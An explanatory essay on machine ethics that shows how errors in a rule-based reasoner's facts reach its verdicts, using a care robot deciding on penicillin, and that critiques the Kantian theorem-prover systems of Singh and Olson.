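# Rule-based ethical reasoners and the facts people give them: how errors in the knowledge base reach the verdict

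## How an ethical reasoner combines facts with a principle

An ethical reasoner is a computer program that applies an explicit moral principle to a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict ("permitted", "forbidden" or "required"). Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how computers might handle moral questions, have built such programs for uses including autonomous weapons, care robots and unmanned aircraft. To forbid a drug under the principle "Do not harm the patient", the program also needs the fact that this drug harms this patient. In nearly every system so far, a person has written such facts down. If a fact is wrong, the program can return a harmful verdict even when its reasoning is correct.

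The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, as a cash machine does when it hands out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to varied situations, and full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. An ethical reasoner is an explicit agent, the kind Moor recommended as the target for research. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the EU's AI Act. The computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, conclude from it that because explicit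 systems are not full moral agents, the developer or deployer has to make sure that their reasoning is ethical. Presumably the developer or deployer is also responsible for the facts these systems use.

Moral and factual questions can be roughly told apart, though the line between them is hard to draw exactly. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, contrast the moral question "should I kill the patient to relieve their pain if they ask me to?" with the factual question of whether a given dose would kill the patient. They also describe a machine that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar level and offers insulin once that level reaches a set threshold. The moral rule in this example is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is factual.

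### The common scheme

Most ethical reasoners fit one pattern:

knowledge base + case description + principle ⊢ verdict

The sign ⊢ means "proves". The knowledge base is the store of facts, definitions and causal rules. A background fact is a single item in it that is meant to describe the world, such as "penicillin cures this infection". The case description is the formal statement of the action and situation to judge, and omissions from it can matter as much as what it includes. The principle is the general moral rule. Many systems also need an ethical encoding, the part of the input that carries values, such as a number for how bad an injury is or a ranking of duties. The pattern is the same whether the principle is Kant's universal-law test, run by a theorem prover, or the principle of double effect, applied to a hand-written causal model.

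Researchers have given much less attention to how facts get into logical form than to what happens to them afterwards. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main implemented systems and found that their case studies used either very simple ways of gathering evidence or an oracle, a stand-in that supplies the information ready-made. One of the systems was an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which could veto an attack. Its designers acknowledged that they were assuming accurate identification of targets, and their test scenarios supplied the relevant information up front. Such a test can show that the program gets from facts to verdict correctly, but not whether it would have had the right facts.

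### Valid and sound reasoning

*Validity and Soundness*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of the entry's examples of a valid argument, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and the conclusion is that every toaster can travel through time.

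A theorem prover, which is software that finds or checks formal proofs from stated assumptions, would accept the toaster argument because it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Model checking, an automatic search through every state that a formal model can reach, has the same limit, since the model is itself a set of assumptions about the world. Logicians also call a proof *procedure* sound when it derives only what follows from its premises, so a sound prover can still produce an unsound argument if a premise is false.

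An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, a reasoner may conclude that a patient should not be given penicillin because the patient's record wrongly lists an allergy to it. If the infection is viral, that conclusion is still right, because penicillin does not treat viruses.

### One robot, five errors

Suppose a care robot must decide whether to give penicillin to Ruth, a resident with a streptococcal throat infection. Its knowledge base holds two causal rules: penicillin cures such infections, and penicillin causes a severe reaction in anyone allergic to it. It also holds the residents' allergy records. The case description names the patient, the infection and the proposed act. The ethical encoding gives a cure the value +10 and a severe reaction −100. The principle adds up the values of all the consequences that the program can derive, requires the act if the total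 is above zero and forbids it if the total is below zero. (A serious system would compare several drugs, but one is enough here.)

If Ruth has no allergy and her record lists none, the total is +10 and the verdict is "required". If she is allergic and her record lists the allergy, the total is 10 − 100 = −90 and the verdict is "forbidden". Both verdicts are correct. The next examples keep the program the same and change only the facts people give it.

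| Error | True situation | What the program has | Total | Verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Ruth never had an allergy | Her record lists one | −90 | forbidden | required |
| Missing fact | Ruth is allergic | Her record is blank | +10 | required | forbidden |
| Wrong case description | Ruth is allergic and her record lists it | The case names her neighbor Joan, who has no allergy | +10 | required | forbidden |
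| Wrong value | Ruth is allergic and her record lists it | A severe reaction has the value −1 | +9 | required | forbidden |
| Outdated record | Ruth's allergy has faded | Her record still lists it | −90 | forbidden | required |

Olans, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history*, estimate that over 30 million US patients have an inaccurate allergy record and would be predicted to tolerate penicillin or a related antibiotic. According to *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score*, most of these records date from childhood and stem from events such as isolated nausea or diarrhea, which do not indicate a true allergy. The cautious-looking verdict in Ruth's case, "forbidden", isn't obviously safe, because studies have repeatedly linked the substitute antibiotics with worse and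 even fatal outcomes, as Olans and colleagues point out. A deletion test, which means removing one background fact and running the reasoner again, would flip the verdict to "required" once the allergy record was gone. A nurse could learn from this which fact to check, but not whether it is true.

The missing record affects the verdict through the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever is not recorded as true is treated as false. The robot adds up only the consequences it can derive. With no allergy on record, it cannot derive a reaction, so it assumes there will be none. Reiter (1977) introduced the convention in *On Closed World Data Bases* with an airline example: if the database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, we conclude that there is none. He stated that the assumption requires "no gaps in our knowledge". This is reasonable for airlines, which know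 their own timetables, but less so for medical records. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, includes an audit of one district hospital in which 114 of 117 drug-allergy boxes were only partly filled in and the other three were empty.

The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the record may be true or false. With no entry for Ruth's allergy, the robot could derive neither "Ruth is allergic" nor "Ruth is not allergic", and a careful designer would have it withhold the verdict until somebody asked her. But staff must then record negative facts too, and as Reiter observed, those usually far outnumber the positive ones. A designer could reasonably use the closed-world assumption for the drug cupboard and the open-world assumption for allergies.

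Closed-world verdicts are also less stable than ordinary proofs. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, but it can under the closed-world assumption, as Poole and Mackworth explain in section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* of their artificial intelligence textbook. If Ruth's allergy is added to the knowledge base, for example, the reasoner no longer concludes "required". Every such verdict therefore depends both on the facts in the knowledge base and on no relevant fact being missing from it.

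In the run with the wrong case description, every item in the knowledge base is true and the reasoning about Joan is correct, but the robot is at the wrong bed. An audit of the stored facts would not find this error, which is why the review of allergy-checking software lists correct patient identification, for example by wristband barcode, as a separate requirement.

The value −100 partly expresses how much a reaction matters morally, so an error in it is not purely factual. But numbers like this usually also depend on facts, such as how severe the reaction tends to be and how often it happens, and a doctor could dispute those with data. Whether a wrong value changes the verdict depends on the size of the mistake. If someone had typed −50 instead of −100, the total for an allergic Ruth would be −40 and the verdict would still be "forbidden". The verdict changes only once the harm no longer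 outweighs the +10 for the cure.

The outdated record produces the same output as the false one, but it was true when someone wrote it. Penicillin allergy often fades. *Prevalence of beta-lactam allergy* gives figures from a study of 740 patients with a history of reactions to penicillin or related drugs. Of those tested within a year of the reaction, 93% had a positive skin test, compared with 22% of those tested after ten years or more. A date on the record would let the program prompt users for a new test. Moor gives an invented example of the same problem, a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works until 2000 and misleads people afterwards, although nobody has changed the code.

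Once somebody notices that a verdict is wrong, they can trace the cause with a systematic method that Poole and Mackworth describe in section *5.5 Knowledge-Level Debugging*. If the proof procedure is sound, a false answer can only come from a false item in the knowledge base. The person debugging therefore starts with the rule that produced the answer and asks a domain expert whether each of its conditions is true. If one is false, they repeat the question for the rule behind that condition. If all are true, the rule itself is wrong. To find Ruth's false allergy, a nurse only has to answer two or three yes-or-no questions and needs no knowledge of logic. A similar search finds a missing item once somebody notices that an expected answer did not appear.

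### When the facts contradict each other

Suppose the robot imports two records, one from a hospital stating that Ruth is allergic to penicillin and one from her family doctor stating that she is not. In classical logic, this contradiction lets the robot prove any statement, which logicians call explosion. From "Ruth is allergic" it follows that "Ruth is allergic or giving her penicillin is required", since an "or" statement needs only one true half. The other record rules out the first half, so the second half must hold, and giving her penicillin is required. The same steps with "forbidden" in place of "required" prove that giving it is forbidden. A proof checker will accept both proofs because every step is valid.

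The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that databases commonly become inconsistent through data-entry mistakes or because they draw on several sources. No general algorithm finds every contradiction. The entry surveys paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not prove every statement. Under such a logic, the conflicting records of Ruth's allergy would not affect the verdict on Joan, though someone would still have to find out which record was right.

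Some simpler reasoners avoid explosion because their language cannot express a contradiction. Reiter showed that a database of only definite clauses (plain facts, and rules with exactly one positive conclusion) is always consistent, even under the closed-world assumption. Such a language cannot store "Ruth is not allergic", so the robot would keep the hospital's record and have no record of the disagreement, which is arguably also a problem.

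The closed-world assumption can introduce contradictions when the knowledge base contains richer statements, such as "A or B". Say Ruth once took penicillin and a painkiller together and reacted badly, and her doctor records that she is allergic to one or the other. Neither allergy by itself follows from the knowledge base, so the closed-world assumption adds that she is allergic to neither, which contradicts the doctor's note. Because of this contradiction, any conclusion now follows from the knowledge base, even though the doctor recorded the uncertainty accurately.

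### Long lists of premises

Ruth's verdict needs only a few facts. Suppose another verdict needs 20, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the errors were not independent, the chance could range from 80%, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 99%, if they always did, for example because one clerk typed the whole record.

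The lower figure matches a general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If twenty premises each have a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being false. The sum includes only the premises the conclusion needs. If a proof uses five such premises from a knowledge base of a thousand, the chance that all five are true is about 95%.

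The 82% is best read as a measure of how often all 20 facts are true, not as the chance that the verdict is right. That chance may be higher, because a verdict can be correct even when one of its premises is false, as with the imaginary allergy and the virus. It may also be lower. The 20 facts do not include the principle or the ethical encoding, and if either is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when every fact is true. They also leave out facts that nobody recorded, and the closed-world assumption adds the unstated premise that each of these is false.

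### Why build reasoners this way

The main attraction of the design is that people can read the premises. Cave and colleagues argue that giving and asking for reasons is part of how morality works between people, since it lets them challenge each other and demand apologies. A machine can take part, they argue, only if it represents its reasons in a form people understand. Dennis and Fisher argue similarly in their 2018 survey that people put up with an odd, unexplained route from a satnav but are less likely to put up with an unexplained violation of their privacy. Explicit rules also let engineers verify the moral reasoning separately from the gathering of evidence. However, it is doubtful whether anyone can supply the facts and keep them right. Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, on which ethics depends heavily,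 although he expected that robots might do well enough in limited settings. Cave and colleagues add that small systematic mistakes can become very serious in total when a system operates worldwide. Even a premise that people can read may go uncorrected. A penicillin allergy label is easy to read, yet *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care* estimates that fewer than 10% of the people who have one are likely to be truly allergic. Doctors also have an understandable reason to leave the label alone, since removing it from the wrong patient could lead to a serious reaction.

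## A theorem prover that applies Kant's universal-law test

Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, a person should act only on maxims, or personal principles, that they could also will everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who needs money and gets a loan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the maxim fails the test. The formula looks suitable for a computer because it concerns the form of a principle and contains no list of wrong acts. But the argument about promises also relies on the fact that people stop believing promises once everyone breaks them.

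Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone follows a bad maxim. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sorts their answers into logical, teleological and practical readings of "contradiction". On the logical reading, false promising fails because promises would no longer exist if everyone made false ones. This reading doesn't work well for violence, since killing would still be possible if everyone did it. The philosopher Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, uses the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would stop achieving its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. This reading can explain why a maxim of killing fails. For example, if all mothers killed their crying children to get some sleep, a mother who did so could have been killed as a baby herself, and she would not be alive to sleep.

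Facts matter in the practical reading because whether a method still works when everyone uses it is a question about cause and effect.

### Maxims and definitions

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built the practical reading into the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The system adds about 100 lines of code to an existing Isabelle version of dyadic deontic logic, a logic of obligation. The logic's basic statement, O{A|B}, means that A is obligatory in circumstances B. The method comes from the LogiKEy project, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) describe in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. They translate a moral logic into ordinary higher-order logic by treating each statement as true or false at each possible world (each way things could be), so that standard provers can work with it.

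Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. For the false promise, C is "I need cash", A is "falsely promise to repay a loan" and G is "I get some easy money". C and G are statements that are true or false at each world, and A becomes one once it specifies who acts. The other definitions build on this triple.

| Term | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
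| s wills the maxim | C → A(s) | If the circumstances hold, person s does the act |
| Effective for s | At every world: (s wills the maxim) ↔ G | The goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim |
| Not universalizable for s | At every world: (everyone wills the maxim) → (not effective for s) | If everyone wills the maxim, it fails to achieve its goal |
| Well-formed for s | At every world: ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) | The circumstances don't already contain the goal or the act |

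The universal-law axiom then states that if a maxim is well-formed for a person and not universalizable, acting on it is forbidden for that person. (Singh's words for the verdicts are prohibited, permissible and obligatory.)

Singh added the well-formedness condition, which doesn't come from Kant or his commentators, after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent without it. It is meant to exclude maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The inconsistency probably arises because the base logic rules out obligations that nobody can meet, and nobody can refrain from eating breakfast in circumstances that already include eating it. Singh considers this a small philosophical discovery, since such a maxim could never guide anyone's action.

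Singh also used Nitpick, a tool that searches for small models. A model assigns true or false to every statement at every world. Nitpick found a model in which the base logic holds but the universal-law statement does not, so the statement does not follow from the base logic. After Singh made the statement an axiom, Nitpick found a model in which all the axioms hold, so they are consistent.

### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

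Singh applies the system to two old disputes about Kant: whether his ban on lying covers jokes and whether it covers a lie that saves a life. Each theorem begins with a list of assumptions, which includes the background facts.

The theorem on lying assumes that to lie is to knowingly utter a falsehood to achieve a goal that requires somebody to believe it. It also assumes what Singh calls the convention of trust, under which nobody believes a particular statement if everyone utters it as a falsehood. In the intended argument, if everyone lies, then by the convention of trust nobody believes the lie. The lie therefore doesn't achieve its goal, and the maxim is forbidden.

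Singh calls the convention of trust uncontroversial. Singh's version is close to true by definition, because people who knowingly utter a falsehood don't believe it, and here everyone is knowingly uttering it. Korsgaard's version has more content. She writes that we believe what people tell us in a given context because people in that context mostly say what they think. This is a claim about human psychology, and it has exceptions. In many families, for example, nearly every adult tells small children that Santa Claus brings the presents, and the children believe it. The lie works even though almost everyone in that position tells it, so it would seem to pass the practical test. A reasoner that applied the convention of trust to every context would forbid this lie because of a false fact.

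Singh follows Korsgaard's observation that a joke is meant to amuse and doesn't depend on deception. In the theorem about jokes, Singh keeps the convention of trust and changes only the definition. A joke is also a knowingly uttered falsehood, but its goal doesn't require anyone to believe it, and the verdict is "permitted".

In the second dispute, a murderer comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. She is, and you want to say that she isn't. If everyone lied to murderers, it seems that murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house. Korsgaard replies that a murderer who asks this question must suppose that you don't know he is a murderer. So even if everyone lies to murderers and he knows it, the lie still works.

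Singh writes this reply into the theorem as three background facts:

- To protect the victim, the murderer has to believe that she is not at home.
- If one person thinks that another is uttering a statement as a lie, the first person doesn't believe the statement (the "convention of belief").
- If everyone follows a maxim, then anyone who thinks that another person takes themselves to be in its circumstances will expect that person to do the act (the "universalizability assumption"). Singh regards this as the heaviest of the three.

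The theorem also assumes that the murderer is at the door. Its verdict is again "permitted".

A false belief about the murderer could reverse this verdict. Korsgaard writes that if murderers normally announced their plans, a universal practice of lying to them would probably not work. Singh notes that, on Korsgaard's view, the right response to an honest murderer is to refuse to answer. Korsgaard also argues that another of Kant's formulas, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means, rules out every lie. Singh's system implements only the universal-law formula, so its verdict would not settle the case for a Kantian even if all its facts were correct.

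### Which assumptions the proofs use

Singh sees Isabelle's ability to list the facts used in a proof as an advantage. The printed proofs include such lists, which differ a good deal from the philosophical arguments.

| Case | Verdict | Background facts and definitions assumed | What the printed proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | forbidden | Definition of a lie; convention of trust | The maxim's form; well-formedness; that the circumstances hold; the universal-law axiom |
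| Joking | permitted | Definition of a joke; convention of trust | The maxim's form; well-formedness; the definition of a joke |
| Lying to the murderer | permitted | What protecting the victim requires; convention of belief; universalizability assumption | Well-formedness of the murderer's own maxim; that he is at the door |

The proof about lying uses neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust, so it would work equally well for an act unrelated to speech.

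Neither of the two "permitted" proofs lists the universal-law axiom. In a comment on the murderer proof, Singh explains that the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and therefore go unused. But in classical logic, failing to prove that an act is forbidden doesn't prove that it is permitted; that step would need something like the closed-world assumption. The permission must therefore come from the two assumptions the proof does use, neither of which is about whether lying works when everyone does it.

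### Why every well-formed maxim fails

The definitions explain how the system can forbid lying without any facts about lying. The arrow in them is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. *Theory CJDDLplus*, the Isabelle source of a variant of the same base logic, defines the arrow this way at each world. The argument starts with an arbitrary maxim (C, A, G) that is well-formed for a person s.

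1. At every world, C → A(s) is false. So at every world C is true and A(s) is false: the circumstances hold and s doesn't do the act. For the same reason, G is false at every world.
2. To will the maxim, s would have to do the act whenever the circumstances hold. So s doesn't will it at any world.
3. It follows that "everyone wills the maxim" is false at every world, since s is one of the people.
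4. An "if … then" statement with a false first half is true. So "if everyone wills the maxim, then it is not effective" is true at every world, and the maxim counts as not universalizable.
5. By the axiom, acting on the maxim is forbidden for s.

None of these steps refers to what the act is. The maxim "When my plants are dry, I will water them so that they grow" counts as well-formed only if, in every world in the model, my plants are dry, I don't water them and they don't grow. The system then forbids me to water them. Oddly, the maxim also counts as effective under the printed definition, because I never will it and the plants never grow, so the two always match.

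Singh reasonably wanted well-formedness to exclude maxims whose circumstances *guarantee* the act or the goal. It would be enough to require one possible world in which the circumstances hold without the act, and one in which they hold without the goal. The printed definition instead requires the circumstances to hold without either the act or the goal in every world. The first model that Nitpick found, which shows that the axiom adds something to the base logic, fits this pattern. It has one person and one world, in which the circumstances are true and the act and the goal are both false.

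The same argument applies to the joke. The theorem about the joke assumes that the maxim is well-formed, so the five steps prove that joking is forbidden, while Singh's proof shows that it is permitted. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", as it normally does in deontic logic, the theorem's assumptions contradict the axiom. I suspect the conflict lies in the definition of a joke. If "the goal does not require belief" is written as the denial of "if the goal comes about, someone believes the statement", then the goal must come about at some world, and well-formedness rules that out. The theorem about the murderer also assumes that your maxim is well-formed, so the five steps prove that this lie is forbidden too, and the theorem's assumptions contradict the axiom in the same way.

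This result follows from the definitions printed in the paper. If Singh's published code defines these terms differently, it would need a separate check. A natural repair is to use the weaker version of well-formedness just described, which would block the five steps as long as willing is judged separately at each world, as it is in the printed proofs. All three applications would then need new proofs, which might well need the convention of trust.

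### What the eight tests cover

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formal system behaves as Kantian ethics should, and used them throughout development. For each test, Isabelle searches for a proof or a countermodel. Singh found that the base logic alone passed none of the tests, an earlier formalization by the philosopher Moshe Kroy passed two, and the new system passed all eight.

Four of the tests concern the logic of obligation:

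- The universal-law principle must be stronger than the base logic.
- An obligation for one person must be an obligation for everyone.
- Obligations must never contradict each other.
- An obligation to do both A and B must be equivalent to an obligation to do A together with an obligation to do B.

Another test requires the system to judge maxims rather than acts alone. The last three test whether it can forbid acts that not everyone could perform, acts that depend on a convention (such as promising), and natural acts (such as killing).

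These tests check the principle, but not whether the convention of trust is true or whether a case description leaves something out. They also check the principle incompletely, because three of them require the system to forbid something and none requires it to permit something harmless. A system that forbids every well-formed maxim can pass all three. A good ninth test would have required the system to permit watering plants.

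### Finding idle and contradictory assumptions

Two simple checks would have exposed the problems above. The first is the deletion test, which showed that Ruth's verdict depended on her allergy record. In the theorem about lying, the verdict would stay "forbidden" if someone deleted the convention of trust, or even replaced it with its opposite, that people go on believing a statement which everyone utters as a falsehood. The convention is listed as an assumption but has no effect on the verdict.

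A fact that has no effect on the verdict is often harmless, since a large knowledge base holds thousands of facts that are irrelevant to a given case. It is a warning sign when that fact is supposed to explain the verdict, as the convention of trust is here. An ethicist might spend a long time checking whether the convention is true, but the answer would not change what the program does.

With a theorem prover, the test needs some care:

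- Any assumption missing from a proof's list can go at once, since the same proof still works without it.
- An assumption on the list may also be unnecessary. The lying proof uses the assumption that the circumstances hold at every world, but well-formedness already implies this.
- If the prover finds no proof after a deletion, it may simply have missed one. A better test is to ask Nitpick for a model in which the remaining assumptions are true and the verdict is false. If it finds one, the deleted fact was needed.
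- If two facts each suffice for the verdict, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and both look idle. Finding such pairs means deleting facts in groups.

The second check is for consistency. Singh ran Nitpick on the axioms, and it found a model with one world and two people. That run didn't include the assumptions of the three theorems, because they are not axioms. For each application, somebody would also have to add its assumptions to the axioms and look for a model of the whole set. If the argument above is right, the set for the joke should have no model.

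Nitpick only searches models up to some size, so a failed search does not prove that the assumptions are contradictory. Benzmüller and colleagues mention a second model finder in Isabelle, Nunchaku, which could serve as a cross-check. A more decisive method is to try to prove the opposite verdict from the same assumptions. If Isabelle proves both "permitted" and "forbidden", the assumptions are contradictory.

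Like the deletion test, a consistency check doesn't show whether a fact is true. "Everyone believes every promise" is false but consistent, and in a repaired system it could change the verdict on false promising.

### Does a Kantian test need fewer facts?

Singh chose Kantian ethics partly because it seems to need little information about the world. A consequentialist program, which judges acts by their results, needs information about the world before and after the act, and its task grows with the number of people affected. A Kantian program evaluates the structure of the maxim, which stays the same size whether the act affects one person or a million. Singh thinks virtue ethics is harder still to automate, since a program would have to represent a person's character. Singh argues only that Kantian ethics is the most natural theory to automate, not that it is the best, and accepts that systems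 ready for use might do better with another.

I think the claim that a Kantian test needs few facts is plausible. The convention of trust is one short statement, whereas a full list of a lie's consequences could go on indefinitely, and a shorter list of premises leaves less room for error. But the facts the test needs are hard to check, because they describe how people would behave if everyone followed a certain maxim, and for most maxims nobody has observed such a world. No trial can measure what would happen to lending if every borrower lied. The printed proofs don't help to settle how few facts are enough, because the proof about lying works without any.

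Singh acknowledges that the system needs some facts. To judge lying, it needs a definition of lying and some knowledge of language and trust. Someone must also write the maxim. Singh says the system is not ready for deployment because no "input parser" yet exists that could turn a real situation into a circumstance, an act and a goal. In one of Singh's examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The parser would have to determine whether the hospital belongs in the maxim, and the theorem prover would test whatever maxim it received.

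A maxim for almost any act can pass the universal-law test if its circumstances are badly chosen. For example, John Doe's maxim to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe passes because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. Kantians reply that the name is not morally relevant, but Singh's system has no definition of relevance, which Singh lists as a limitation.

The opposite mistake is to forbid something harmless. Critics of Kant have worried that a man's maxim of marrying a man fails the test because, if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often answer that the right maxim is to marry the man one loves, which everyone could follow. Singh points out that finding this maxim requires knowing the social fact that people generally marry for love and not solely because of their partner's gender. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules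 of thumb or machine learning to pick out the relevant circumstances.

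## A Kantian logic that claims to need only non-moral facts

In April 2026, Olson published another formal version of Kant's test, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), in which the verdict on false promising does depend on facts about trust. Olson objects to systems that start from moral axioms such as "do not harm". These axioms apply to an act regardless of its purpose, so they don't distinguish someone who reduces pollution out of duty from someone who does it for publicity. People must also list their moral intuitions in advance. Under a ban on harm, for example, a surgeon who cuts a willing patient does wrong unless somebody writes in an exception. Hooker and Kim (2018) raised a similar objection in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* and derived their principles from the formal properties that reasons need to be coherent.

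FULL has a single moral axiom, Kant's universal-law formula in its practical reading. According to Olson, everything else it needs is "non-normative" background knowledge. If so, the people who maintain the knowledge base need no views on ethics and can check its contents as they would any other facts.

### Rules for willing and causing

A maxim in FULL consists of an act and a purpose, written For(act, purpose). Singh's maxims also included circumstances, which Olson leaves out for now because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want, as John Doe did with his name. In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, though she doesn't intend to. Her maxim is For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money).

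To will something, in this logic, is to be committed to bringing it about. Six rules connect willing, acting and causing:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | If an act causes a result, then whenever someone does the act, the result holds |
| R2 | Whoever wills something does not will its opposite |
| R3 | Whoever wills something also wills everything that follows from it |
| R4 | Willing has preconditions; in particular, whoever wills anything is alive |
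| R5 | Whoever acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose |
| R6 | If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose |

Olson defends R6 by arguing that a rational person who does something for a purpose must believe it is a means to that purpose. The rule is stronger, because it treats the act as a cause of the purpose even if that belief is false.

### The universal law and the test

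To turn a maxim into a universal law, FULL replaces names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Any other name in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim turns into "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone":

∀x (x wills that x has travel money → ∃y (x makes y a false promise))

The next step in the test is to assume that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. If a contradiction follows from these assumptions and the knowledge base, the maxim is forbidden; otherwise it is permitted. An act is required for a purpose if leaving it undone for that purpose is forbidden.

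Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible unless someone can prove it permissible. A gap in the knowledge base still tends to produce "permitted", as Ruth's blank allergy record did, because the test grants permission whenever no contradiction follows. A "permitted" verdict also requires showing that no contradiction follows, which no general algorithm can do in every case.

### The proof about the false promise

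Olson gives Karli three background facts:

- **B1:** Somebody else also wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** Promising a person to repay gets you travel money only if that person believes the promise.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, somebody makes a false promise.
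2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, promising gets nobody travel money there, so Karli's false promise to Jan doesn't get her any. By R3, Karli wills this too.
4. Karli also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she therefore wills that her false promise does get her the money.
5. By R2, she can't will both. The maxim is forbidden.

Step 3 contains a slip. B2 as printed applies to the term "promise", but the proof substitutes "false promise", which is a separate term in the logic. Olson classifies false promises as a kind of promise, but B2 isn't stated for every kind. Read literally, B2 doesn't cover false promises, so no contradiction follows and Karli is permitted to go ahead. Stating B2 and B3 for all kinds of promise fixes this, and the results below assume that fix unless they mention the printed version.

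### Murder and never helping

In the second example, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The background facts are that murdering a rival achieves this only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, everyone who wills to be hired over a rival murders that rival, so somebody murders Karli, and murdering Jan doesn't secure her the job. As with the promise, she wills both that her act works and that it doesn't.

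The third maxim is never to help anyone, to have time for leisure. Its background facts are that everyone wills leisure time and that nobody stays alive without someone else's help. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive. But by R4 she must be alive to will anything, so by R3 she also wills to be alive.

Olson uses this difference to separate perfect from imperfect duties. When the contradiction concerns the maxim's own purpose, as with the promise and the murder, the duty is perfect and forbids ever doing the act for that purpose. When it concerns a precondition of willing, the duty is imperfect, and Karli only has to help someone at some point. The formula for this imperfect duty is a little odd because it literally obliges Karli to help someone in order to have leisure time. This happens because the definition of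 "required" keeps the purpose of the forbidden omission.

### Removing facts one at a time

The paper doesn't vary the background facts, but its definitions determine what would happen if it did. The table below shows the results of the deletion test for each proof, removing one item at a time and leaving the rest in place. It also shows what happens if the test skips the universal law and assumes only that Karli wills her maxim.

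| Maxim | Item removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | B1: somebody else wants travel money | forbidden |
| False promise | B2: the money depends on belief | permitted |
| False promise | B3: belief depends on nobody lying | permitted |
| False promise | The universal law | forbidden |
| Murder | It works only if nobody murders you | permitted |
| Murder | Somebody wants the job over Karli | permitted |
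| Murder | The universal law | permitted |
| Never helping | Everyone wants leisure | permitted |
| Never helping | Staying alive takes help | permitted |
| Never helping | The universal law | permitted |

In most rows, a single missing fact turns "forbidden" into "permitted". With no background facts, FULL would permit Karli to lie, murder and never help. *Deontological Machine Ethics* raises the same worry about consistency tests in general, which may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims unless designers add subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. In FULL, the background facts serve that purpose.

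B1 is idle because Karli herself wants travel money, by R5, so the universal law already applies to her.

FULL forbids the murder only if someone else wants the job over Karli, and that could easily be false. Suppose Jan applied only to please her parents and hopes to be turned down, and Karli has no other rival. An accurate knowledge base would then contain no rival, and FULL would permit the murder. Olson concedes that the rival is a strong assumption and defends it by saying that Karli can never be completely certain that nobody shares her aims. But the proof needs a rival to exist, and Karli's uncertainty shows only that one might. In any case, whether it is wrong to kill Jan surely doesn't depend on whether she wanted the job, so the error lies in the principle and better facts would not correct it.

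The proof about helping also depends on *everyone* wanting leisure. If just two people didn't, they could help everybody, including each other. Karli would then stay alive under the universal law, and her maxim would be permitted.

### Contradictory facts

Olson's test requires a consistent knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains a contradiction and nobody checks for it, every maxim fails, because the contradiction is there before the test begins. Every act and every omission is then forbidden for every purpose, which means every act is also required.

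True reports can cause such a contradiction. R5, R6 and R1 together imply that anyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. Suppose the knowledge base records that Bob took a herbal remedy to cure his cold, and that he still has the cold. Both facts may be true, but they contradict each other in FULL.

### One lie ends all trust

B3 is false as written, because it implies that a single false promise, made by anyone to anyone, would stop everybody from believing promises to repay. People have always made some false promises, and lenders still lend. The paper does not state the consequences of B3 given below, but they follow from its rules.

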